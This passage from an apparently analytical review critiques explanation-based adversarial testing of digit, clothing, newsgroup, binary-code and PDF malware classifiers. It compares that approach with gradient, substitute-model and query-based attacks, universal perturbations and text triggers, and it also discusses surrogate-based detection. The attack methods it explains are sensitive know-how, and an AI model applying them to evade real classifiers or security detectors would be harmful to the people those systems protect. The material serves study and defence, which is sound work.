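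The control therefore damages the image much less than the test does. The comparison shows that the surrogate chooses pixels better than chance. A stronger baseline would be the 50 pixels that are brightest on average in images of the digit, which take one line of code and no queries to the network to find. If they worked as well as the surrogate's choice, the surrogate would add nothing to crafting digit images, however faithful it was. Guo and colleagues don't report testing this baseline. Margins matter less in the clothing images, because clothes fill more of the frame, but the average image would be a useful baseline there too.

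The control also doesn't account for how unusual the altered images look. A three with a hole in its stroke is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because of the hole itself, regardless of what information it removed. Fifty random pixels, half of them in the margin, rarely make such a hole. A fairer control would cut holes of similar size elsewhere in the stroke.

The confidence intervals give only limited support for the result. A 30% draw from MNIST contains about 18,000 images, roughly 1,800 of each digit. A rate measured on 1,800 images has a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points, so almost any gap visible in a plot would be statistically significant. The 50 repeats vary only the images, so they don't test whether the result would hold for a network trained again from scratch. All the images also come from the networks' training data.

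The synthetic control is harder to assess because the paper describes it in two ways. In the list of procedures, every pixel of the control images has a random value, but in the results section, 50 to 150 pixels do. The reported rates are also puzzling. If a network must put every image into one of ten classes, and the same random images serve as the control for each class, the ten rates must average exactly 10%, so they can't all be extremely low. Perhaps an image counted as positive only above some level of confidence, or the control images differed between classes, but the paper doesn't report either. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), as NeurIPS was then called, one referee took the measure's abbreviation, PCR, to mean principal component regression and asked why the paper didn't use accuracy.

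### Could a person still read the images?

A person can easily read a digit that has moved towards a corner, but perhaps not one with 150 pixels blanked. In the 2017 paper, Guo and colleagues argue that their method is better than LIME because the 150 pixels it selects in an image trace the digit's contour almost perfectly. If the 150 pixels in a class-level map trace the contour even roughly, blanking them erases most of the digit.

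The synthetic images have the opposite problem. If 150 bright pixels trace a three, people may well be able to read it, in which case the network should classify it as a three.

Both worries are smaller at 50 pixels. About half of the synthetic images succeeded at that level, so some of them were probably real pathological inputs, but the number is unknown. Guo and colleagues print examples and describe them as recognisable or noisy, but the main text reports no test in which people tried to classify them, and none of the three reviewers asked for one.

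Such a test would take little effort. One could show a few people the blanked images at each of the five levels, ask them which digit they see, and plot their accuracy next to the network's. If, for example, people still read 90% of the digits with 75 pixels missing and the network read only 30%, the 60-point gap would measure the network's weakness. If people and the network failed at the same rate, there would be no weakness to report, even though the network's accuracy would fall just as steeply.

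### Swapping one word

For the text experiment, Guo and colleagues returned to the two classifiers that separate posts about PC hardware (the "IBM" group) from posts about Mac hardware, 1,945 posts in all. They took the surrogate's four most influential words for each class.

| Classifier | IBM words | Mac words |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | dos, controller, pc, windows | mac, apple, quadra, edu |
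| Support vector machine | ide, gateway, dos, pc | mac, Macintosh, quadra, apple |

"Quadra" was a line of Mac computers. They then took one post from the IBM group, in which a user tells another where to buy heat sinks, and replaced the word "dos" with one Mac word at a time. The table gives each classifier's confidence that the post belonged to the IBM group.

| Replacement for "dos" | Random forest | Support vector machine |
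|---|---|---|
| None (original post) | 94.20% | 93.47% |
| mac | 10.80% | 0.01% |
| apple | 13.00% | 1.72% |
| quadra | 16.60% | 0.41% |
| Macintosh | 58.00% | 0.24% |
| edu | 19.70% | 60.47% |

The two weakest swaps, "Macintosh" on the random forest and "edu" on the support vector machine, hardly worked. "Macintosh" isn't among the four Mac words that the surrogate found for the forest, and "edu" isn't on its list for the support vector machine. The results match the surrogate's lists better than they match common sense, by which "Macintosh" should affect both classifiers and "edu" neither. This is good evidence that the lists describe these particular classifiers and not just the subject of the posts.

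This example is only one post, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often the swap works across the data set or what happens when "mac" replaces an unimportant word.

Each swap also makes two changes, removing a cue for IBM and adding one for Mac. Deleting only "dos" would separate their effects. Without that test, the "edu" row gives a rough estimate for the support vector machine, if its score is a weighted sum of the words. As long as "edu" doesn't itself count towards IBM, deleting "dos" alone would leave a confidence of at least 60.47%, so most of the fall to 0.01% would come from adding "mac". The same reasoning doesn't work for the random forest, because a word's effect in a decision tree depends on which other words are present.

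The altered post is also doubtful as an adversarial example. Its advice about heat sinks would fit either newsgroup. The word "dos" appears in a closing joke about having installed a virus called MS-DOS, which is followed by another joke about Windows. Replacing "dos" with "mac" gives a human reader less reason to file the post under IBM too, so it is sensible for the classifier to become less sure, although a reader's confidence would hardly fall from 93% to 0.01% because of one word.

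### The trouble with "edu"

"Edu" is the ending of American university addresses and has no obvious connection with Mac hardware. *Real world datasets*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that classifiers trained on the newsgroup collection easily overfit to the headers of the posts, and lists the sender's affiliation with a university among the features they pick up.

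The scikit-learn demonstration uses four other newsgroups and a simpler classifier. "Edu" is among the top ten words for three of the four groups, but those lists also contain "the" and "of", so "edu" may be there mainly because it is common. Stronger evidence comes from stripping headers, signatures and quoted passages from the test posts. The classifier's F-score (a measure that penalises both missed posts and false matches) then falls from 0.88 to 0.77, although the subject of the posts hasn't changed.

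The examples that Guo and colleagues print fit this account. For one of them, a Mac post, both their method and LIME list "edu" among the four words that most influence the random forest's decision. The sender wrote from an Apple address, and "edu" occurs in the printed text only in the message number and e-mail address of the person being quoted.

The heat-sink post already contains "edu" in its headers because its author was using a university network, so replacing "dos" with "edu" adds another copy of the word. The effect depends on how the classifiers represent words, which the paper doesn't specify. If the features record only whether a word occurs, the extra copy changes nothing, and the "edu" row is equivalent to the missing test of deleting "dos". Deleting "dos" would then lower the random forest's confidence in IBM from 94.20% to 19.70%. But in that case, adding "Macintosh" must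 have raised that confidence from 19.70% to 58.00%, which would be strange. It seems more likely that the features record how often a word occurs, and that the extra "edu" counted as further evidence for Mac.

This makes "edu" the most useful discovery in the text experiment. Adding "mac" to a post changes its topic at least a little, but an extra university address in the header doesn't change the message, and few readers would notice it, so the resulting post would be adversarial in the full sense. The discovery also suggests an obvious fix, stripping the headers, signatures and quotations and retraining the classifier. Guo and colleagues list "edu" with the other keywords and don't discuss it.

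### One result for two conclusions

Guo and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that if crafted samples succeed in exploiting the classifier, this "indicates the correctness of the patterns" that their method extracts. They also use the success of the same samples to show that the classifier has weaknesses. The reasoning becomes circular if either conclusion is then used as a reason to believe the other.

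A heat map's accuracy and a weakness in the network are separate conclusions, and either can hold without the other. Suppose a heat map for threes marks exactly the pixels that the network uses, and the network uses them because they form the stroke of the three. Blanking them makes the network fail, so the map is right, but the network has no weakness, since a person would fail too. With the off-centre digits, the weakness is real, but the network would have failed on them even if the map had ranked the central pixels in completely the wrong order.

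A failed attack would have been just as ambiguous. If the network had still recognised the digits with their top pixels blanked, the heat map might have been wrong, or it might have been right and the remaining pixels were enough for the network to identify the digits.

To test the map, its pixels have to be compared with pixels chosen in some other sensible way, while a test for a weakness in the network has to compare it with a person. The 2018 paper compares the map's pixels with random ones, which is a weak test of the map, and neither paper reports a comparison with people.

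Checking an explanation against something other than crafted inputs also helps. Guo and colleagues could do this for the text classifiers because the random forest and the support vector machine have their own feature rankings, which the surrogate's top words matched. This match shows that the word list is about right without anyone having to fool either classifier. The digit and clothing networks have no built-in ranking, but one could create a known answer by training a digit network on images in which every three has a small mark in one corner, then checking whether the mark appears in the heat map for threes. Liu and Yang planted flaws in their stroke models for much the same reason. If the mark appeared, an image with the mark and no digit would be a fair test of the network, because the evidence for the map would no longer depend on whether the image fooled the network.

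## Gradient-based attacks on the same kind of classifier

Guo and colleagues compared their chosen pixels only with random ones. A gradient-based attack, the standard way to fool an image classifier, is a much stronger baseline. It requires the network's weights but no surrogate or explanation.

### One step along the gradient

A loss function, $L(x, y)$, measures a network's error on an image $x$ whose true class is $y$. It is low when the network gives the true class a high probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel raises the loss.

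Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative changes by the same amount, $\varepsilon$. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes all 784 derivatives for a digit in one backward pass through the network.

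On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, people can read these digits easily because each pixel is essentially ink or background, and a change of 0.25 doesn't turn one into the other.

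They explain the effect with a linear model, whose score is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. If there are $n$ pixels and the average size of a weight is $m$, the step changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For a digit and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, that is $196m$, the same as turning 196 pixels of average weight from black to white. Random noise of the same strength has little effect because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

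For a logistic regression that separates threes from sevens, the step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern added to the images consists of the signs of the model's weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a three and a seven. A person can therefore look at all 784 weights of a supposedly readable model and still not see why the attack works.

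The attack works well, but it is doubtful that the linear argument also explains why deep networks fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* assumes that a network is roughly linear around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its altered version usually fall on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one.

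### Repeated steps

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the allowed range whenever a step leaves it, so no pixel ends up more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.

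In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for each image were very similar, with no outliers. Based on this, they conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better. Networks they trained on images altered by PGD were more than 89% accurate on MNIST against the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

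### An example with two features

Suppose that a classifier has two features between 0 and 1, and that its logit is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 8\max(x_1, x_2) - 4$$

The classifier accepts an input if either feature is above 0.5. The input $(1, 0.9)$ has a logit of 4, so the classifier accepts it with a probability of 0.982.

Only the larger feature affects the score, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero. One gradient step of 0.3 lowers $x_1$ to 0.7 and leaves $x_2$ at 0.9. The logit is now 3.2 and the probability is 0.961, so the attack has had almost no effect.

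Repeating the step works. After the first step $x_2$ is the larger feature, so the second step lowers it to 0.6. The next two steps lower $x_1$ to 0.4 and $x_2$ to 0.3, where the probability is 0.310 and the classifier rejects the input. PGD can succeed this way only if its limit lets each feature move far enough. If neither feature may move by more than 0.3, the lowest reachable point is $(0.7, 0.6)$, where the probability is still 0.832, so no attack within that limit can succeed.

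Now fit a linear surrogate to the target's logits at the four corners, where both features are 0 or 1. The logit is −4 at $(0, 0)$ and 4 at the other three corners. The best fit is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = -2 + 4x_1 + 4x_2$$

Both features have the same positive weight, so someone reading the surrogate would try removing both. Setting them to zero gives a logit of −4 and a probability of 0.018. This works on the first attempt, and doing the same works on every input the classifier accepts. But it changes the features by 1.9 in total, about twice as much as necessary, since lowering each one to just under 0.5 would take a total change of just over 0.9.

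The surrogate also misrepresents each feature's individual effect. At $(1, 1)$, removing $x_1$ lowers the surrogate's prediction from 6 to 2, but the target's logit stays at 4 because $x_2$ is enough by itself. A weighted sum can't represent "either one is enough". A fidelity score based on class labels wouldn't reveal the problem, since the surrogate and the target agree on all four corners.

A decision tree would do better here. It could test whether $x_1$ is above 0.5 and, if not, whether $x_2$ is. These tests would match the target's decisions everywhere and show exactly how far both features have to fall. In this example, the choice between a linear model and a tree matters more than the choice between a surrogate and a gradient.

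### Nonsense images and changes that work on any input

One can also use gradients to make pathological inputs by starting from noise and repeatedly raising the probability of a chosen class, instead of raising the error on a real image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used gradient ascent and an evolutionary search to make images that look like static but that networks classify with 99.99% confidence. The evolutionary search mutates images at random and keeps those with the highest scores, so it uses only the network's outputs.

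Evolved images reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations for digits, but ImageNet was harder. Changing pixels independently gave a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, while building images from regular shapes and repeated patterns gave a median of 88.11% after 5,000.

Some of the patterned images show what the network responds to. Those classified as a one tend to contain vertical bars, and those classified as a baseball have red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues write that once people know which class the network assigned, they can often begin to see why. These images give a kind of global explanation, but it is incomplete because separate runs found different features for the same class. Retraining the digit network to put such images in a separate class didn't solve the problem, because the search found new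 images that fooled it.

These searches make images one at a time, but an attack can also find a single pattern that fools the classifier when added to most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such a pattern in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) by going through a set of photographs. Whenever the pattern so far failed to change the network's label for a photograph, they computed the smallest extra change that would, added it to the pattern, and scaled the result back to the allowed size. No pixel value changed by more than 10, and the brightest values in a photograph are around 250. Across six networks, the patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 photographs that were not used to make them. A pattern made for one network, VGG-19, changed at least 53.6% of the labels on each of the other five.

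A universal perturbation covers as many inputs as a global explanation does, but it doesn't show which features the network depends on. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the photographs and reran the procedure, they got a pattern that was almost uncorrelated with the first but fooled the same network. They also retrained one network on perturbed images, but this helped only a little. A new pattern still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7%.

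Wallace and colleagues (2019) describe an equivalent attack on text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They use gradients to choose a few words that push a model towards a particular prediction when added to any input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later project that builds on this work, gives the example of a single word that makes a sentiment classifier label negative texts as positive. Longer triggers are usually nonsense because the search updates each word separately.

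A single-word trigger is as easy to read as the lists that Guo and colleagues extracted from the newsgroup classifiers, where "mac" had much the same effect. Gradient-based attacks on text can therefore be readable, because a person can understand one word in isolation but not one pixel.

### Substitute models

An attacker without the weights can't compute the target's gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes a way round this, which is to train a second network, called a substitute model, to imitate the target. The attacker computes gradients on the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target. The substitute is a surrogate because it is fitted to the target's outputs, but nobody interprets it to understand the target. The attack depends on transfer, meaning that images that fool the substitute also fool the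 target.

They begin with about 100 images, ask the target for a label for each, and train the substitute on those labels. Then they create more images to ask about:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_k(x))$$

$F_k$ is the substitute's score for the target's predicted class $k$, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The formula's purpose is to find the directions in which the substitute's score changes fastest, where more labels are most useful, although it looks like an attack. They label the new images, retrain the substitute and repeat, doubling the number of images each time. When they used random noise as queries instead, the substitutes failed to learn. TREPAN also generates its own queries, but it uses them to fit a tree that a person can read.

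The attack can work even when the substitute is a poor copy of the target. In one test, the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and used them to start a substitute for a digit network hosted by the company MetaMind. After six rounds, the substitute classified only 67.00% of MNIST test digits correctly, but the target misclassified 78.72% of the images crafted on the substitute with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Starting from 150 MNIST images instead raised the substitute's accuracy to 81.20% and the target's error rate on the crafted images to 84.24%.

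It seems that a rough substitute can be useful, but that a more accurate one usually works better. Papernot and colleagues conclude that a substitute's accuracy has no strong correlation with transfer, based on three substitutes for a traffic-sign classifier, the least accurate of which did as well as the others or better. But in their own results for nine substitute designs on MNIST, the correlation works out at about 0.88, and at about 0.81 without the design that copies the target's own. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, also states that transfer improves as the substitute learns the target's decision boundary more accurately.

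An attack that uses a substitute's gradient can work better than one that uses the target's own. Some defences make the network's output nearly flat around ordinary images, so the gradient gives little guidance. Papernot and colleagues tested one of these, defensive distillation. The fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to the defended network but succeeded when it used the gradient of a substitute, which had no such flat regions.

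For example, in the two-feature classifier, one step of 0.6 along the target's gradient moves only $x_1$ and leaves the probability at 0.961. A step of 0.6 along the linear surrogate's gradient moves both features, to $(0.4, 0.3)$, and the target rejects the input. The surrogate is wrong about the effect of $x_1$ alone, but its gradient gives a better direction for a single large step than the target's own gradient.

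Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, also used logistic regression as a substitute, and found that it needed fewer queries than a neural network before it stopped improving. Someone else might fit a logistic regression to a target's labels as an explanation, and the two uses differ in what people do with the model afterwards.

They also worked out how to attack a decision tree, which has no useful gradient because its output is constant within each leaf and jumps between leaves. The method finds the input's leaf, looks for a nearby leaf with a different class, and changes only the features tested on the path between them. In the two-feature tree, the input $(1, 0.9)$ falls into the leaf for inputs with $x_1$ above 0.5. The path to the leaf for rejected inputs passes through both tests, so both features have to drop to 0.5 or below.

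These changes are very small, averaging 1.05% on MNIST by the researchers' measure of total change, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on the neural network, the logistic regression and the support vector machine. The attacker needs the tree itself, but anyone who fits a surrogate tree already has it, and following its branches by hand amounts to the same attack. However, the altered input barely crosses the tree's thresholds, so if the tree copies the target imperfectly, the input may not cross the target's boundary.

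### How the methods compare

| | Gradient attack on the target | Gradient attack on a substitute | Readable surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights | Labels for chosen inputs | Outputs for a set of inputs |
| Cost | One backward pass per step | Hundreds or thousands of queries, then the same | Fitting the model, then a person's time |
| Change to the input | Slight, across most features | Slight, across most features | Large, in a few features |
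| Scope | One input, or most inputs for a universal change | The same, if the change transfers | A class or the whole classifier |
| Readability | Usually none for images | Usually none for images | A list of features and their weights |
| Weakness found | Any direction that raises the error | Directions that both models share | Reliance on features that a person can identify |

"Slight" and "large" refer here to the change in each feature. Slight changes to many features can add up to more than large changes to a few. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 gives a total of as much as 196, while blanking 50 pixels gives at most 50. A person would see faint grey mottling in the first image and holes in the stroke in the second. Neither measure fully captures how easily someone could still read the digit.

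The access needed for a readable surrogate also depends on the method. DMM-MEN, the mixture of regressions, uses the classifier's probabilities, which contain more information than the labels needed to train a substitute. Fitting DMM-MEN takes far longer than a backward pass, but the user fits it only once and can then craft as many inputs as they like.

Neither paper by Guo and colleagues compares its crafted inputs with gradient-based ones, so neither shows whether choosing pixels with the surrogate works better than choosing them with the gradient. This matters to a developer, who could use either method.

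The closest comparison is in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Besides the fast gradient sign method, Papernot and colleagues used an algorithm that ranks pixels by the substitute's derivatives and changes only the top ones, by the full range. It therefore changes a few pixels a lot, as the tests by Guo and colleagues did. When it changed 7.14% of the pixels (56), an average of only 14.70% of the images fooled the target. When it changed 28.57% (224), the average was 55.53%. When they made the total change equal, the two methods performed about equally well.

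In the 2018 experiment, filling 50 pixels chosen by the surrogate got about half of the synthetic images accepted. That figure can't be compared directly with the 14.70%, because the two measure different things. Papernot and colleagues altered real digits, chose the pixels using substitutes that had started from only 150 images, and measured the effect on a different network. Guo and colleagues built their images from scratch and had fitted the surrogate to thousands of the target's outputs. A fair comparison would give both methods the same network, the same digits and 50 pixels to change, then count how many of the results fool the network while people can still read them.

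### Patterns that people cannot see

The methods may also find different weaknesses, in which case comparing only their success rates would leave out much of the difference between them. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that data sets contain patterns that predict the class but are too fragile or faint for people to use. A network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns too. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) quotes their conclusion that the resulting vulnerability is "a property of the dataset", and notes that this would explain why attacks transfer between very different models. The models learn the same patterns because they learn from similar data.

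If this is right, a heat map is a poor tool for finding such weaknesses. Guo and colleagues' maps show only 150 pixels. A faint pattern spread over the other 634 wouldn't appear on them, but it could still change the score a great deal, because many small changes add up, as they do in the fast gradient sign method.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models* (Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) provides indirect evidence for this. Feldsar and colleagues trained simple surrogate models on the predictions of image networks, as one would for an explanation. When a network and its surrogate disagreed about an image, they took this as a sign that someone may have tampered with it. They tested 23 attacks, nearly all of which use gradients.

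On MNIST, the best version of this alarm used two surrogates on raw pixels, a logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which gives an image the most common label among the most similar training images). It flagged an image only if both disagreed with the network. It caught 91.35% of the images that had fooled the network and falsely flagged 2.45% of unaltered ones. Because the surrogates usually disagreed with the network on the images that fooled it, someone who read them would have learned little about why the attacks worked.

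Disagreement doesn't prove that the surrogate was right, because the attack might have pushed the network towards one wrong digit and the surrogate towards another. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow found that even a simple model, a decision tree trained on MNIST, misclassified at least 47.20% of the images crafted against each kind of model they tried. But in the detection experiment, the detector flagged only 6.69% of the altered images that had failed to fool the network. Those were presumably the weaker attempts, but the low figure suggests that the alterations usually didn't change the surrogates' answers.

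Feldsar and colleagues also tried alarms based on how much the two models' probabilities differ and on how confident the surrogate is. These worked better on Fashion-MNIST, where each caught almost 98% of successful attacks with false alarm rates between 5% and 6%. They report similar results against an attacker who knew what kind of alarm to expect but didn't have the trained alarm itself.

The results on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, are harder to interpret. Surrogates that worked on raw pixels were too inaccurate to use, so Feldsar and colleagues trained them on the network's internal activations instead. Simple disagreement between surrogate and network caught 75.52% of successful attacks overall, but only about 20% for two of the PGD settings. These surrogates require access to the network's internals, and their inputs mean little to a person, so we can learn less about explanations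 from them. Surrogates are also not always the best detectors. On MNIST, an existing detector called MagNet caught every successful attack, with a false alarm rate of 5.32%.

Such an alarm would probably be much worse at catching inputs that someone crafted by reading the surrogate. Blanking the pixels with the largest coefficients lowers the surrogate's own score for the class, so both models would often fail on the same input and no alarm would sound. Feldsar and colleagues didn't test such inputs.

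Removing the invisible patterns might make explanations more useful. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on its own adversarial images, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its weights became noticeably more localised and easier to interpret. A surrogate of such a network might show more of what an attacker could exploit, but Goodfellow and colleagues didn't fit one.

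### Combining surrogates, gradients and queries

The most efficient attacks on hidden networks now combine a surrogate with queries to the target. In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) step along the surrogate's gradient, then check the target's scores to see if it helped. If it didn't, they try the opposite direction. If no surrogate gradient helps, they choose random directions from those the surrogate responds to.

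With one surrogate, this attack fooled the ImageNet network VGG-16 on 99.9% of 2,000 photographs, with a median of 6 queries. Without the random directions, the surrogate's gradients succeeded on only 58.55%. Another network, Inception-v3, took a median of 18 queries with one surrogate and 9 with four. The surrogates were publicly available networks that other people had trained for the same task, and none had been fitted to the target's outputs. Their success supports the idea that networks trained on the same data share many weaknesses. The method needs the target's scores, not just its labels.

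*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) presents ECLIPSE, an attack that also uses an explanation. It estimates the target's gradient by changing individual pixel values and recording how the score changes, which takes one query per value. To avoid wasting queries, it uses a local surrogate network to produce a heat map and increasingly limits the search to the areas the map marks as important. It also blurs the gradient estimates so that each one covers neighbouring pixels. Unlike the heat maps of Guo and colleagues, this one describes a single image, and only the program uses it.

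In tests, ECLIPSE altered 150 photographs of cats until the target network classified them as dogs. JPEG compression, which websites routinely apply to uploaded pictures, often destroys such alterations. After compression, 89.33% of the ECLIPSE images lost less than 0.3 of the target's confidence in "dog", compared with 26.67% for the best of three rival attacks. A detector trained to spot altered images did no better than chance on the ECLIPSE images. However, two of the rivals needed fewer queries.

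It isn't clear how much the heat map contributed. Panebianco and colleagues attribute the resistance to compression mainly to the coarser changes that blurring produces. Running the same attack with a random mask of the same size would show whether the heat map helped.

Research on deployed systems has moved away from attacks that require the weights, because outsiders seldom have them. Panebianco and colleagues call full access to the target an unrealistic assumption and describe a shift towards attacks that use only queries. Many commercial image services return confidence scores for their top few classes, which is enough for ECLIPSE and similar methods.

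## Testing and repairing binary-code and PDF malware classifiers

Most security classifiers work on program code or file properties instead of images, and their users often don't have the network's details or its training data. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) adapted the mixture of regressions to two such classifiers, one that finds where functions begin in compiled programs and one that detects malicious PDF files. Like DMM-MEN, LEMNA needs only the classifier's outputs, but it fits a new mixture around each input instead of one for a whole class.

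### Why neighbouring bytes belong together

A compiled program is a long string of bytes, each usually written as two hexadecimal digits. An instruction often takes several bytes, so a single byte often means little by itself. For example, 31 can begin an exclusive-or instruction, which is common in the middle of functions. But the sequence 31 ed 5e opens a standard start-up routine called _start. A good explanation of why the network marked that 31 as a function start should pick out ed and 5e together.

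LEMNA encourages this with a constraint called fused lasso, which limits the total difference between neighbouring weights:

$$\sum_{j=2}^{M}|\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S$$

Here $\beta_{kj}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in regression $k$, $M$ is the number of features, and the user chooses $S$. Suppose five neighbouring bytes have the weights 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The absolute differences between adjacent weights add up to 2. For the weights 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 they add up to 4, so a limit of 2 permits the first pattern but not the second.

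The elastic net in DMM-MEN also keeps correlated features together, but it ignores their order. Fused lasso makes sense only if the order means something, which it does for bytes but not for a list of PDF properties. Guo and colleagues therefore set the limit $S$ to 0.0001 for the binaries and 10,000 for the PDFs. The PDF limit is so loose that it has practically no effect, so the PDF results test only the mixture. Taken literally, the limit for the binaries means that no two of a regression's 200 weights can differ by more than 0.0001, so the ranking of the bytes depends on tiny differences. Raising this limit tenfold hardly changed the results, but the paper reports no run on binaries without the constraint, so it's hard to tell how much fused lasso helps.

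### One input at a time

To explain a prediction, LEMNA makes 500 variants of the input by blanking random features, much as LIME does. It then fits up to six regressions to the classifier's outputs for these variants, alternating between assigning variants to regressions and refitting each regression to its variants. The explanation consists of the largest weights in the regression that best approximates the classifier near the original input.

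This is a local explanation, so it shows only which features made the network flag one particular PDF. Those features may be quite different for another malicious PDF. Finding the general pattern requires running the method on many inputs, at about 10 seconds each. Explaining all 25,040 test sequences for one of the binary classifiers took about 2.5 hours on a server running 30 threads.

In return, the surrogate only has to match the classifier in a small region, and it doesn't need thousands of real examples from the class. LEMNA also trains the surrogate on variants of an input with features missing. These are closer to the altered inputs that someone trying to fool the classifier wants to know about. DMM-MEN's class-level heat maps came from ordinary images, so their fit was little evidence of how the network would respond to changed pixels.

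### Three tests of an explanation

For the binary-code classifiers, Guo and colleagues compiled a standard collection of 2,200 binaries at four optimisation levels, from O0 (none) to O3 (the most), and trained a separate recurrent network for each level. The networks read up to 200 bytes at a time and label each byte as a function start or not. Precision and recall were at least 98.57% at every level. The PDF classifier is a plain feed-forward network trained on data from 4,999 malicious and 5,000 benign files. It uses 135 features, such as the number of JavaScript markers, each reduced to 1 if non-zero and 0 otherwise. It classified 98.64% of the test files correctly.

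The three tests of the explanations resemble the blanking, transplanting and synthetic tests on images, except that the list of top features is different for every input:

- The deduction test blanks the top features in the input.
- The augmentation test copies the values of the top features into a random input from the opposite class.
- The synthetic test keeps the top features and fills all the others with random values.

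In the positive classification rate, "positive" means classified as the original input's class, whether or not that class is "malware". If the explanation is right, the rate should be low in the deduction test and high in the other two.

With 25 features on the O0 binaries, the rates were 5.79%, 93.94% and 98.04%. Using fewer features also had a large effect. Blanking the top five bytes lowered the rate to 25% or less, and replacing five features in a PDF's list flipped the label in 75% of cases. LEMNA beat both LIME and a random choice of features throughout, and LIME did no better than random on the PDFs.

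Random features are again an easy baseline to beat. In the printed examples, the bytes that matter lie within a few positions of the supposed function start, while random selection draws from the whole sequence. Selecting the 25 bytes nearest the start would be a much stronger baseline and would require no surrogate, but Guo and colleagues don't report trying it.

As with the blanked digits, the results don't show a weakness in the classifiers, because code without its opening bytes may no longer be the start of a function. The PDF tests change a list of 135 numbers and never produce a file. An attacker would need a file that still opens and does its damage, and some combinations of features may be impossible in such a file.

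Guo and colleagues also compared how closely LEMNA's and LIME's surrogates match the classifier's output. On the binaries, the root mean square error was 0.0102 to 0.0196 for LEMNA and 0.1527 to 0.1784 for LIME. On the PDFs, the errors were 0.0264 and 0.1178, a gap of about 4.5-fold rather than the order of magnitude they describe. They measured these errors at the original inputs, one point per surrogate, so the figures don't measure how well either surrogate predicts the effect of changing an input.

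### From many local explanations to a general pattern

Because 25,000 explanations are too many to read one by one, Guo and colleagues suggest grouping similar ones. In their own analysis, they grouped identical explanations and picked representative cases. Grouping gives something close to a global account of the classifier, because a pattern that recurs across many inputs is probably a rule the classifier has learned.

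Some of the rules were familiar. The O0 network had learned the usual opening of a function, 55 89 e5, which saves one pointer and sets up another. About 95% of O0 functions begin this way. The O1 network used the return instruction that often ends the previous function. Only 30% of functions at O2 and O3 match the well-known patterns, and the explanations at those levels revealed less obvious ones, such as instructions that fetch a function's first argument.

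However, these percentages describe the code, and the paper doesn't report how many explanations fell into each group, so a reader can't tell what share of the network's decisions each rule accounts for. The earlier objection to LIME's small set of representative examples also applies to the cases printed in the LEMNA paper.

A count over the whole data set is more informative. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the PDF classifier and counted which features most often ranked near the top of its explanations. Two features that count JavaScript elements dominated the explanations for the malicious class. One of them was non-zero in 88.0% of malicious files and 6.0% of benign ones. This makes it an excellent clue, but they point out that an attacker might evade the classifier by avoiding or disguising JavaScript. They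 also found features with no plausible connection to security, such as the number of US-letter-sized boxes, which they regard as quirks of the data.

They didn't build evasive files, but the LEMNA paper includes a real malicious file that the classifier missed. Both of its JavaScript features were zero, and LEMNA listed those zeros among the reasons for the misclassification. So the reliance on JavaScript does cause errors, although one file isn't enough to tell how often.

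In *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, Warnecke (2024) later automated the selection of typical explanations. He concluded that many existing security models don't necessarily solve the problem they were trained for.

### Repairing an error

One error of the O0 network shows how the repair works. The network missed the start of a _start routine, and LEMNA attributed this mainly to two bytes, 50 fd, in the jump instruction just before the routine. That instruction almost always occurs in the middle of a function, but here it was the last instruction of a special region of the program, and a new function followed. The network gave too much weight to the jump and too little to the bytes 31 ed 5e.

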